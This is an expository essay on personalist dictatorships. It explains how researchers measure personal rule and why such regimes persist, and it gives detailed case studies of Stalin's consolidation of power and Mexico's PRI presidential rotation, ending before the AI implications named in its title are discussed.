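# Why Personalist Dictatorships Persist and Recur, and What This Implies for Advanced AI

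## What personalist rule is, and three ways it can persist

A personalist dictatorship is an autocracy in which one person has discretion over policy, appointments and the security forces. Idi Amin's Uganda, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Vladimir Putin's Russia are well-known cases. A country's formal constitution is a poor guide to whether it has such a ruler, because he may hold elections, head a party or wear a uniform like any other autocrat. He differs from other autocrats in that no party committee, council of officers or royal family is strong enough to overrule or replace him.

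Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* reviews research that links personal rule to heavier repression, more war at home and abroad, state failure after the ruler falls, and poor economic performance. Even the most dominant rulers have needed officers to command troops, officials to collect taxes, and police to watch opponents. Much of the theory of dictatorship concerns what these people can demand in return, and it is newly relevant because advanced AI may be able to do part of their work.

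### Four kinds of dictatorship

Most researchers start from a classification that sorts dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes four main answers.

In a dominant-party dictatorship, a ruling party has that control. Mexico was one for most of the twentieth century. When General Manuel Ávila Camacho handed the presidency to Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer he had picked, the party kept ruling as before. In a monarchy, a royal family has that control, as in Iran before 1979, where Reza Shah Pahlavi's son succeeded him. Military rule, in this scheme, means rule by officers who can constrain one another. Bolivia had military rule for two years from 1969, when the commander-in-chief seized power and the top commanders governed as a junta. It became a personalist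 dictatorship in 1971, when Colonel Hugo Banzer, backed by a right-wing faction of the army and two political parties, took over and set up a regime under his personal control.

The Bolivian sequence shows why a dictator's military background does not determine whether his regime is military or personalist. Another widely used data set, by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, counts a dictatorship as military if its leader has ever been an officer. By that definition Amin's Uganda was a military regime, but Geddes and her co-authors class it as personalist because Amin shut most of the army out of decisions. The officer definition yields more than twice as many years of military rule as their classification does. A personalist ruler also doesn't have to come from the army. Putin has governed since 2000 by removing the checks that the legislature, the courts and the regional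 governments once placed on him, as CNAS's *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021) describes.

### From fixed labels to a yearly score

The 2014 data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. A regime here means the formal and informal rules that determine which group holds power and who can influence that group. It begins when someone takes power undemocratically, or when an elected government rigs the rules against its competitors. It ends when the incumbents lose an election and leave, when force removes them, or when they change the rules about who may hold power. Besides the four main types, the data include small categories for oligarchies, such as South Africa before 1994, and for elected governments supervised by the army, as well as hybrids that mix party, military and personal rule.

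Critics of the scheme have objected most to its giving each regime a single label for its whole life. A party dictatorship whose leader slowly subdues the party is still coded as a party dictatorship. The political scientist Milan Svolik complained that such types "are neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive", since a regime can have a strong party, a political army and a dominant leader all at once. Personalization is the process by which a leader gains power at the expense of colleagues who could once constrain him. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that it can go a long way without ending in full personal rule, and that a static label doesn't capture this change.

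In 2018 Geddes, Wright and Frantz answered the objection with an index that gives every dictator a score for every year. It rests on eight observable signs. Four concern the party and civilian office:

- Access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader.
- The leader created a new support party after taking power.
- The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee.
- The party has no executive committee, or has one that merely approves the leader's decisions.

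The other four concern the armed forces and police:

- The leader personally controls the security apparatus.
- The leader promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his own group, or forces others to retire.
- The leader has created a paramilitary unit, a presidential guard or a new security force loyal to himself.
- The leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

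The score comes from a two-parameter item response model rather than a simple count of these signs. Examiners use the same technique to infer a student's ability from right and wrong answers. In the model's standard form, the probability that a leader with hidden personal power θ shows a given sign is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here b is how powerful a leader typically has to be before the sign appears, and a is how sharply the sign separates strong leaders from weak ones. The model estimates θ from the signs, and the index expresses it on a scale from 0 to 1.

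Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that, on the military side, Mao Zedong scores for loyalty-based appointments soon after taking power in China in 1949, but for personal control of the security apparatus only from 1964. The 11 dictators who took those two steps in that order averaged 0.37 over their time in office, close to the mean for all dictators. Fidel Castro's Cuba followed a civilian path, with loyalty-based appointments in 1959 and a new umbrella party under Castro's leadership in 1961. The 28 dictators who did the same had a higher average, 0.61. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for 18 years without showing any of the eight signs, is at the bottom of the scale.

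An index of this kind can understate a leader's power, because most of the signs it measures are things a leader does to gain control. A leader who inherits an obedient army and has no need to purge it may score lower than one who is still fighting for control.

### How far the measures agree

Other researchers have measured personal rule in other ways, and the list of personalist regimes changes a great deal with the measure. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six measures. Three were designed specifically for dictatorships: the fixed categories, the yearly index, and a score by Gandhi and Sumner based on facts such as how many posts the ruler holds and whether relatives hold office. The other three are stand-ins from general data sets: the Polity project's rating of the constraints on a country's chief executive; an index of executive dominance from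 V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that pools the judgements of thousands of country experts; and a measure of how many branches of government can veto a change of policy.

Scholars agree fairly consistently on which countries are dictatorships but largely disagree on which dictatorships are personalist. Blattman and his co-authors coded each measure of personalism as yes or no for every autocracy in every year, then correlated the results. The correlations run from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. At 0.2, one measure accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in another. By contrast, eight rival measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate at between 0.73 and 0.92.

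Some of the mismatch arises because cutting a continuous score at its midpoint discards information, and because the general measures were not designed to measure personalism. But the purpose-built measures do not agree much better. The categories and the yearly index, by the same three authors, correlate at 0.43, and the yearly index and the Gandhi–Sumner score correlate at only 0.13. All six measures classify Chile as personalist for most of Augusto Pinochet's rule, but they disagree about Mao. Even the two Geddes measures disagree about Iran, under both the Shah and the clerics.

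Every statistical finding about "personalist regimes" is therefore a finding about the countries that one measure selects. When Blattman and colleagues ran the same test of economic growth with all six measures, personalist autocracies did clearly worse than other autocracies on only two of the six. So a result that holds across several measures deserves much more weight than one that rests on a single index. A null result from a single index is weak evidence of no effect, because noise in a measure usually biases the estimated relationship towards zero. The figures on duration below come almost entirely from the Geddes data, so they also call for some caution.

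### How common it has become

Personalist regimes made up 23 percent of all dictatorships in 1988 and 40 percent by the mid-2010s. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright gave those numbers in *Foreign Affairs*, in a passage that Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* reproduces.

Much of the rise in the personalist share of dictatorships came from the disappearance of other kinds. Geddes and colleagues found that the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, and that military regimes had been in decline since the 1980s. If there were 100 dictatorships, 23 of them personalist, and half of the others disappeared, the personalist share would rise to 37 percent with no new personalist regimes. New autocracies did form in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, but the jump from 23 to 40 percent is still not good evidence that the number of personalist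 regimes nearly doubled. The yearly index is somewhat better evidence of a real shift, since the average score among dictators rose more or less steadily from 1950 to 2010.

There is no precise current count of personalist dictatorships. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Blattman and his co-authors put the number at "a few dozen", depending on the measure. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. If 40 percent of autocracies were still personalist, as in the mid-2010s, there would be about 37 personalist dictatorships, which fits that estimate. But the 40 percent share and the count of 92 come from data sets with different rules, so 37 is only an order-of-magnitude figure.

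V-Dem's division of the 92 autocracies into electoral and closed does not show how many are personalist, because one person can dominate either kind. The analysis site Re: Russia gives the split as 57 electoral autocracies, which hold elections without the freedoms that would make them fair, and 35 closed ones. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) has the same limit, since it rates political rights and civil liberties. It reports that the share of countries rated Not Free rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2025, and that 19 countries fell from Partly Free to Not Free. Autocracy has clearly spread, but these totals do not show how much of the increase is personal rule.

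Lists of current cases also depend on judgement. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, a 2025 article based on interviews with political scientists at the University of Oslo, includes Russia, Belarus, China, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua. China is on the list because Xi Jinping has taken personal control of the party, the state and the army. A scheme that gives each regime only one label would still classify China as under party rule.

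### Leader, regime and autocratic spell

Personal rule can persist in at least three senses. The leader can stay in power, the regime can outlast the leader, or autocracy can outlast the regime. When Islamist militants assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, the regime fell too, but clerics built a new dictatorship in its place. Autocracy itself ends only in cases like Tunisia in 2011, where members of the old elite helped move the country towards democracy.

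Researchers call an unbroken run of years without democracy an autocratic spell. Iran has been in one since at least 1925. By 2010 that spell had included two regimes and four rulers (two shahs and two supreme leaders).

| What persists | What ends it | Median duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | The ruler loses office | 5 years | Escribà-Folch and Timoneda |
| The regime | A different group, under different rules, takes control | 14 years for all autocracies; 8 for military and personalist regimes | Geddes and colleagues |
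| The autocratic spell | Democracy begins | 23 years | Geddes and colleagues |

The 8-year figure combines military and personalist regimes, while the 23-year figure covers spells of every kind, measured with the Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland data. The median spell is 28 years when measured with a common cut-off on the Polity scale. By either measure, a typical spell that includes military or personalist rule is long enough to contain several regimes.

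Even good researchers have reached wrong conclusions by confusing the three. In a well-known study of democracy and development, Adam Przeworski and his co-authors used data on spells and concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and her colleagues point out that the study had actually shown that crises do not make democracy more likely. If crises brought down several dictatorships in a row and a new one replaced each of them, such data would not record any of the collapses.

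This is common. Between 1946 and 2010, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than one leadership change in four led to democracy.

In personalist regimes, the fate of the regime follows that of the leader more closely than in other autocracies. In monarchies, leaders lose office about twice as often as regimes fall, and in party dictatorships the gap is wider. In personalist dictatorships the two rates are nearly the same. Oslo political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen told Science Norway that the chance of collapse is above 50 percent when a personalist ruler dies or is removed. This is partly true by definition, because if a regime is a group of people gathered around one man, a successor with a different group counts as a new regime. But the definition still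 allows a personalist regime to outlive its founder, and some do. François Duvalier's son inherited Haiti, and Geddes and her co-authors treat the two Duvaliers as one regime. In Venezuela, US forces removed Nicolás Maduro in early 2026, but it was still unclear what would become of his regime when Freedom House published its report in March.

Personalist regimes are fairly short-lived, lasting much less time than party dictatorships and monarchies, yet personal rule is at least as common as it was a generation ago. The number of regimes at any time is roughly the number that form each year multiplied by how many years they last on average. If personalist regimes lasted 8 years on average, the world would need four or five new ones a year to keep the total at 37. If they lasted 24 years, it would need one or two. The true average is longer than the median because a few strongmen, who are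 also the best known, hold on for decades. Even so, personalist regimes can be both short-lived and common only if new ones keep forming. Some form when one strongman replaces another. Others form when an elected leader dismantles the checks on his office, as Daniel Ortega did in Nicaragua decades after the Somoza family's dictatorship fell, or when the head of a party or junta breaks free of his colleagues.

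Breaking free appears to help a leader stay in office. Of the 466 dictators in the data behind the yearly index, 93 never took any of the eight steps. Excluding Brezhnev and Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso, who lasted 14 years, they held office for 2.7 years on average, compared with 8.8 for all dictators. But Escribà-Folch and Timoneda caution that short tenures also produce low scores, because a leader who falls in his second year has had little time to purge anyone.

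How personalization affects a regime's survival depends on who founded the regime. "Why Dictatorships Fall", a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018), found that personalization makes military-led regimes last longer and party-led regimes end sooner. The result for military regimes makes sense given how juntas leave power. Officers who rule as a group usually negotiate their exit and hand over to civilians. A strongman has much more to fear from leaving, so a personalized military regime tends to fight on where a junta would have made a deal. In the same team's 2014 data, 69 percent of personalist leaders were exiled, jailed or killed after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party dictatorships.

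A ruling party starts from a stronger position because it can replace a leader and carry on, as Mexico's did. It loses that ability once its committees exist only to approve one man's decisions. According to the same chapter, the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to throw the regime into crisis. Senior party members therefore have good reason to stop a leader from gathering that much power, but they have to act together to do so, while he can promote, demote or arrest them one at a time.

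## Stalin's Soviet Union: how a leader escapes the colleagues who chose him

The Soviet Communist Party of the 1920s had committees that could overrule and dismiss its leaders, and Joseph Stalin rose through them. Delegates to party congresses elected a Central Committee, which elected the Politburo, up to ten men who decided major policy. By the end of 1938, Stalin's police had shot most of the Central Committee elected in 1934, and he alone decided who took part in governing.

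Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, describes Stalin's gradual rise, in which he defeated his rivals and then subordinated the party's institutions to himself. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who wrote that supreme authority in the Soviet Union took only two forms, oligarchy and dictatorship, and that dictatorship existed only under Stalin. The same party therefore moved from oligarchy to dictatorship under Stalin and returned to oligarchy after him.

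### From general secretary to dictator

In April 1922 Stalin became General Secretary, a post with little prestige that put him in charge of the Secretariat. Together with the Orgburo, the Secretariat assigned party officials to jobs across the country. Stalin attended 94 of the two bodies' 122 meetings that year, according to party archive figures in Wheatcroft (2004), *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*. He attended 10 of 81 in 1926 and none from 1930 on, because by then men he trusted ran them. Local party secretaries who owed their jobs to the Secretariat had a large say in choosing delegates to the party congresses. Stalin thus gained influence over the delegates, who elected the Central Committee that was supposed to supervise him.

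Vladimir Lenin, the party's founder, foresaw some of this. *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'* (1956) quotes a letter in which Lenin called Stalin "excessively rude" and asked his comrades to find a way to remove him from his post. They discussed the letter after Lenin's death in 1924 but kept Stalin on. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of the most senior Politburo members, wanted Stalin's help against Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war and whom they feared more.

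Stalin then removed his rivals one group at a time, each time with help from people he would later turn against. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped him force Trotsky out of the war ministry in January 1925. When they broke with Stalin later that year, Nikolai Bukharin, Aleksei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky helped him defeat them, and at the end of 1927 the party expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. Bukharin and his two allies then objected to the seizure of grain from the peasants, and Stalin removed them from the Politburo in 1929 and 1930 with the votes of men he had promoted. All three became candidate (non-voting) members of the Central Committee in 1934, but in the official ranking of 68 candidates Bukharin was 59th, Rykov 65th and Tomsky 67th.

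Until then, defeated rivals had usually lost their careers but not their lives. That changed after December 1, 1934, when a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. The same evening, on Stalin's initiative, a state official signed an order for the courts to carry out death sentences for terrorism at once, without waiting for appeals for mercy. The Politburo approved it two days later. In September 1936, Stalin and an ally, Andrei Zhdanov, telegraphed the Politburo from the resort of Sochi to demand that Nikolai Yezhov take over the ministry that ran the secret police. According to *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*, the Politburo agreed in April 1937, again on Stalin's initiative, to set up two five-man groups, which took over its urgent business.

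Yezhov's police then destroyed the party elite. They arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, or 70 percent, mostly in 1937 and 1938. They also arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the congress that had elected the committee. Few of these people were newcomers or old opponents. Khrushchev pointed out that 80 percent of the delegates had joined the party before 1921, and the congress met after Stalin's rivals had lost. Historians still use Khrushchev's figures, but his account of motives calls for caution because he had risen during the purge and had good reason to put all the blame on Stalin.

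The Politburo went on issuing thousands of decisions a year, but it hardly met. The figures below are Wheatcroft's.

| Year | Central Committee meetings | Politburo meetings | Decisions at Politburo meetings | Decisions in its name by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 7 | 80 | 1,295 | 299 |
| 1931 | 2 | 57 | 1,303 | 2,577 |
| 1934 | 2 | 18 | 309 | 3,627 |
| 1937 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 3,403 |
| 1940 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3,293 |

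These numbers somewhat exaggerate the change. By the early 1930s, formal sessions had as many as 60 or 70 attendees and over 100 agenda items, and those present mostly approved drafts or sent them back for more work. Much of the real discussion had moved to Stalin's office. Wheatcroft argues from the office's visitor records that Stalin was fairly collegial for most of his rule and became a tyrant only as he aged.

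But a leader can consult colleagues who have no power to stop him. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) describes a "ruling group" after the purges that consisted of Stalin and four to eight others. He chose its members and set the agenda, place and time of its meetings, often late at night, and nobody kept a record. The paper dates the end of collective leadership to 1936–38. *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship* (Rees 2004) uses a similar date, with one chapter on Stalin's path "from oligarch to dictator" between 1924 and 1937 and another on the path "from dictator to despot" after that. So the disagreement is mostly about how Stalin treated his colleagues, and much less about whether they could still have removed him after 1938.

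### Why the inner circle lets it happen

Svolik first published a general explanation in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A dictator shares power with an inner circle, the officials, officers and allies who take part in the main decisions and could remove him. No court can enforce the bargain between them. If he breaks it, they can only rebel, usually by staging a coup, and they may die if it fails.

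The leader's colleagues also can't always tell what his moves are for. A new police chief may be a sensible appointment or a step towards their arrest, and they can't risk their lives over every appointment they dislike. So they let small grabs for power pass. Each one leaves the leader a little stronger, which makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed and the threat of one less believable. Svolik calls a ruler a contested dictator while the inner circle can still threaten him, and an established dictator once it no longer can.

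An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that stopping a real power grab is worth 100 to the inner circle, and that a failed rebellion costs it 150. Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and q the probability, in the circle's eyes, that the leader's latest move really was a grab. If the move was harmless, even a successful rebellion gains the circle nothing. Rebellion then pays only if

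p × q × 100 > (1 − p) × 150.

Suppose also that p starts at 90 percent and falls by 10 points after each grab that succeeds.

| Successful grabs so far | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How sure the circle must be before rebelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | More than 17% |
| 1 | 80% | More than 38% |
| 2 | 70% | More than 64% |
| 3 | 60% | Certainty only breaks even |
| 4 | 50% | Rebellion loses even with certainty |

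At the start, the leader's colleagues have reason to rebel if they see about a one-in-six chance that he means to grab more power, so his first moves have to look routine. After three power grabs, they no longer have reason to rebel even if they are certain of his intentions. Stalin's steps roughly follow this order, from personnel paperwork in 1922 to mass arrests in 1937.

Most leaders in such a world would never get that far. Suppose that each of the first three power grabs has a 50 percent chance of being fully discovered, and that the circle rebels when it is. The leader's chance of surviving is 55 percent for the first grab, 60 percent for the second and 65 percent for the third, so about 21 leaders in 100 would survive all three. This fits the pattern that many dictators fall early while a few become almost impossible to remove.

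The example treats the inner circle as if it were one person, but real plotters have to recruit one another in secret. Boix and Svolik model that problem directly. Let κ be the share of all political power that a government needs in order to rule, and λ the share that the leader controls himself. He makes up the difference with allies. The fraction of those allies who must desert him for a rebellion to succeed is

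ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

If a government needs 60 percent of all power (again an invented figure) and the leader controls 10 percent, then 40 percent of his allies have to desert. If he controls 30 percent, two-thirds of them must, and as his share approaches 40 percent, the plotters need nearly everyone. Each ally joins only if the challenger's offer seems to be worth more than ρ*(r + b), where r is the punishment for a failed rebellion and b is what the leader gives in return for loyalty. A stronger leader therefore makes each ally more hesitant and raises the number of allies the plotters need.

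In this model, regular meetings let the allies check what the leader is doing, so they don't have to treat every bad year as a sign of cheating. Rules of this kind can last for decades, as they did in Mexico, but they work only while the allies can still carry out a rebellion. The Politburo's formal rules hardly changed after the purges, but Stalin no longer had a reason to follow them.

It is still odd that Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model of ruling coalitions by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. If three men have power 3, 4 and 5, any two can eliminate the third, but the stronger survivor would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker man therefore won't take part, and all three are safe. By that reasoning, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have kept Trotsky as protection against Stalin.

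The most likely explanation is that Stalin's colleagues misjudged how strong he and Trotsky each were. Trotsky's fame and his army were easy to see, while Stalin was building his power in personnel meetings that attracted little attention. His colleagues may also have expected to survive a defeat. Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, argues that life at the top of a dictatorship is not always as ruthless as much of the literature suggests. A Politburo member in the 1920s could reasonably have believed this. The party even readmitted Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1928, though Stalin had them shot eight years later.

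### When the rebellion comes and fails

Rebellion by insiders is a danger for most dictators. Svolik counted how dictators left office between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of the changes of leader broke official rules or established conventions, as Gehlbach and colleagues report, and the military had a part in almost half. Of 303 dictators who lost office by non-constitutional means, regime insiders such as officers and ministers removed 205 (68 percent), and popular uprisings removed 32.

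About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, examines what dictators do after surviving one. A coup attempt exposes the leader's enemies, and its failure lets him remove them. Insiders who stayed out of the plot have also seen that another faction might have taken their places, so they have some reason to accept measures that protect him. The paper therefore predicts that the leader's power will jump after a failed coup, whereas in Svolik's model it accumulates in small steps.

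They tested this with data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, including 139 failed coups, and measured personal power with the yearly index of eight signs. A dictator's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.009 in an ordinary year and by 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt. They then compared each leader with himself in the three years before and after the attempt, allowing for military spending, oil income, national income and growth. The predicted score rose from 0.37 at the time of the attempt to 0.50 two years later.

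Sierra Leone had one of the sharpest rises. In March 1971 the army commander, John Bangura, joined an attempt to overthrow Siaka Stevens, and other officers arrested Bangura. Within a month Stevens had brought in troops from Guinea, proposed a new paramilitary force, and pushed through a constitution that made him executive president. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. Vladimir Putin faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, and his score rose from 0.54 to 0.61 over the whole decade.

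A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that these leaders were about to tighten their grip anyway. The study therefore compared 23 leaders who had survived a coup attempt with a group that had similar earlier scores, drawn from 39 leaders who had faced a successful coup but no failed one. This comparison assumes that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. A year after the attempt, the survivors scored 0.06 higher than the comparison group. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it isn't conclusive, because leaders who survive a coup may already have been stronger in ways the index doesn't capture.

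The placebo tests check whether dictators use any violent shock as an excuse to grab power. If they do, failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars should have had much the same effect as failed coups. Timoneda and colleagues found no strong short-term rise in personalism after either, which supports their view that a challenge from inside the regime is what matters.

Two other results limit the finding. The jump was mainly in control of the army and police, and the change in control of the party was too small to distinguish from chance. The long-run effect was also weaker than the short-run one, and at best marginally significant. A failed coup seems to speed up personalization more reliably than it raises its eventual level.

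Stalin never faced a coup attempt, and his rise is closer to Svolik's gradual path, but his police invented conspiracies against him. Khrushchev described an officer in Leningrad who offered to spare a tortured prisoner's life if the prisoner memorized a script about a terrorist "center" and recited it in court. Stalin learned very little about his enemies from these invented plots, unlike a ruler who faces a real coup attempt, but they gave him an excuse to arrest almost anyone.

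### How collective rule came back

Stalin's control over his colleagues weakened twice. During the Second World War they ran large parts of the war effort and regained some independence, and after the war he attacked them one after another to restore his control. From 1950 to 1952 his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The others met without him 39 times in the first year, 38 in the second and 42 in the third, with fixed members, responsibilities and agendas. Boix and Svolik see both episodes as support for their model, because war and illness changed the balance of power without any change in the party's rules. Two episodes in one country can't prove the model, but the second explains why collective rule returned so quickly after Stalin died in March 1953, since his colleagues had already been practising it.

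Their first joint act was to remove the most dangerous man among them, Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the security police. The others had him arrested in June 1953. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that their coalition model fits this case. If three men have power 3, 4 and 5 and Beria has 10, the three can eliminate him together because their combined power is 12. Afterwards, none of them dares to turn on another.

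Gehlbach and colleagues note that if a fifth man with power 20 joins the group, everyone is safe. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but the man with 10 would refuse to help because he would be removed next. This is a neat explanation of why Stalin's strongest lieutenants had an interest in keeping him alive. None of them removed him, and his personal rule ended because he died.

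Khrushchev came to dominate the new leadership, and in June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to dismiss him. According to Boix and Svolik, they feared that his attacks on Stalin's record and his growing habit of acting alone were a prelude to their own removal. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. The army flew the committee's members to Moscow, and they sided with him. He then behaved much as a leader does after a failed coup, expelling his main opponents from the leadership, dismissing the defence minister who had just helped him, and in 1958 becoming prime minister as well as party leader.

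Even so, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev and the other organizers secured the support of the head of the KGB, the security police, and called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea. The Presidium told him to resign, and the Central Committee approved his removal the next day. He retired on a pension. His successors gave the posts of party leader and prime minister to different men so that nobody would again hold both.

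The police were one reason the leader's colleagues could remove Khrushchev in 1964 but not Stalin in 1937. Stalin's police chief, Yezhov, owed him his position and arrested Central Committee members one at a time, so anyone who tried to organize the rest was likely to be arrested first. After Beria's fall, the leaders put the security police under the party leadership as a whole, and in 1964 its chief could join the plot against Khrushchev.

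The plotters against Khrushchev also had a Central Committee that could act. It had settled a leadership fight in 1957, so Khrushchev could hardly deny its authority when it turned against him seven years later. In 1937, by contrast, the police were arresting the committee's members faster than they could have organized, and the full committee never examined most of the cases.

Finally, Khrushchev had made failure much less dangerous for the next plotters by sparing the men who tried to remove him in 1957. He sent Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Georgy Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Twenty years earlier, Stalin would have had both men shot. In the invented example above, a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success is never worthwhile when failure means a loss of 150. If the loss is only 30, rebellion becomes worthwhile once the inner circle is more than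 30 percent sure that the leader is seeking more power.

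## Mexico under the PRI: a dictatorship that kept replacing its ruler

Mexico's ruling party replaced its president on a fixed date, so no one had to plot in secret to remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. Between 1934 and 2000, eleven men held the office, each for a single six-year term. All belonged to the party that took the name Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1946.

Mexico was still a hierarchical autocracy. The president chose the party's candidates for governor, dominated Congress and picked his own successor. Officials at every level took bribes, and the party falsified election results when it needed to. In 1968 troops fired on student demonstrators in Mexico City, and in the 1970s the security forces tortured and killed suspected guerrillas. A president had nearly as much discretion as some personalist rulers, but he had to give up power after six years.

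### How the ban on re-election took hold

"No re-election" was a slogan of the revolution that began in 1910 against Porfirio Díaz, who had ruled for most of the years since 1876. The principle was still weak in 1927, when Congress changed the constitution so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. He won in July 1928, and a Catholic militant shot him dead about two weeks later. His death left the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, the most powerful man in the country. In September Calles told Congress that he would never return to the presidency, and in 1929 he founded the party to bring the revolution's generals and regional bosses into one organization.

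Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that Calles could strike a deal with the other warlords only because he ruled out his own re-election. But ruling out re-election didn't stop him from dominating the government after he left office. Three presidents served between 1928 and 1934, while Mexicans called Calles the *Jefe Máximo*, or supreme chief. He influenced the choice of ministers and took over the war ministry when generals rebelled in 1929. President Pascual Ortiz Rubio resigned in 1932 after Calles turned the party's leading politicians against him.

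Lázaro Cárdenas, who became president in 1934 with Calles's approval, broke that arrangement. In June 1935 Calles publicly attacked the strikes that Cárdenas was tolerating. Cárdenas dismissed Calles's allies from the cabinet, put loyal officers in important commands, and relied on unions and peasant leagues for support. In April 1936 he had Calles put on a plane to the United States. Cárdenas could then have become supreme chief himself, but in 1940 he handed the presidency to General Manuel Ávila Camacho and let him govern. The bargain that lasted until 2000 owes at least as much to those two decisions as to the promise of 1928.

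### Why presidents left on time

A constitutional amendment of 1933 barred former presidents from ever holding the office again and members of Congress from serving consecutive terms. Each new president also brought in his own ministers and officials, so thousands of posts changed hands every six years. Politicians who missed out under one president could hope to do better under the next, and they would all have lost that hope if a president had stayed on.

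If a Mexican president had stayed in office after his term ended, everyone would have recognized it as a power grab, whereas Stalin's early power grabs could pass for routine appointments. Around 1950, supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested keeping him in office past the end of his term. Cárdenas and other senior figures opposed the idea, and Alemán left in 1952.

Magaloni uses a simple game to explain why most dictators can't make such a bargain. A rival first decides whether to build a conspiracy. The dictator then decides whether to give him a concession, such as money or influence over policy, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel. A rival who has built nothing can't punish the dictator, so the dictator gives him nothing. But concessions don't work on a strong rival either. Let O be the value of holding supreme office, v the chance that a rebellion succeeds, r the cost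 of rebelling, and f the share of power that the conspiracy brings even without a rebellion. The rival rebels whenever

vO − r > fO.

This condition does not depend on the size of the concession, because the rival keeps it whether or not he rebels. The dictator therefore can't use concessions to secure a dangerous rival's loyalty, and men who are now loyal have a reason to become dangerous.

Magaloni's solution is a party that controls appointments and that its members expect to last. The dictator gives up some of his power to choose who gets which post, and in return ambitious people invest in party careers. Suppose a loyal member has a chance n of entering such a career, that his first post will be worth o next year, and that its value then grows at a yearly rate π through promotion. If he values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the career is worth

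nδo / (1 − δ(1 + π)).

In an invented example, the presidency is worth 10 a year and δ is 0.9, so holding it for life is worth 100. A rebellion has a 30 percent chance of success, for an expected gain of 30, but preparing and carrying it out takes away 15, so it is worth 15. If the first party post is worth 4, its value grows by 2 percent a year and the chance of getting it is one in two, a loyal career is worth about 22, so the politician waits. If the president reserves the posts for his friends and the politician's chance of getting one drops below about 34 percent, rebellion becomes the better choice.

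The ban also makes the presidency less worth seizing. With these numbers, six years in office are worth 47, so the same rebellion would lose about 1. The ban has this effect only if the plotter believes other politicians would enforce it against him too.

The bargain survived even though the outgoing president alone chose his successor. Magaloni notes that the president had to convince several powerful men that each had a reasonable chance of being chosen. Presidents therefore kept their choice to themselves until late in the term, and ministers who wanted the job had a strong reason to stay loyal until then.

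Politicians who lost out within the party could also leave it and run against it, because Mexico, unlike the Soviet Union, let opposition parties compete, though on very unequal terms. Magaloni argues that such elections strengthen the ruling party's factions against the dictator, because a faction can threaten to run its own candidate, which is much less dangerous than a coup. Dissident generals ran against the official candidate in 1940 and 1952. In 1988 Cárdenas's son Cuauhtémoc, who had left the PRI, did so well that the party claimed only about half the vote, in a count that many Mexicans considered fraudulent.

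### Parties that constrain a leader and parties that don't

Most dictators have a party, but few of their parties have repeatedly replaced the ruler, as the PRI did. *Constraining Dictatorship* (Meng, 2020) reports that between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and autocracies had a legislature 85 percent of the time. Yet 44 percent of leadership changes in autocracies over the same years were not peaceful. An earlier article by Meng, *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (2019), found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader.

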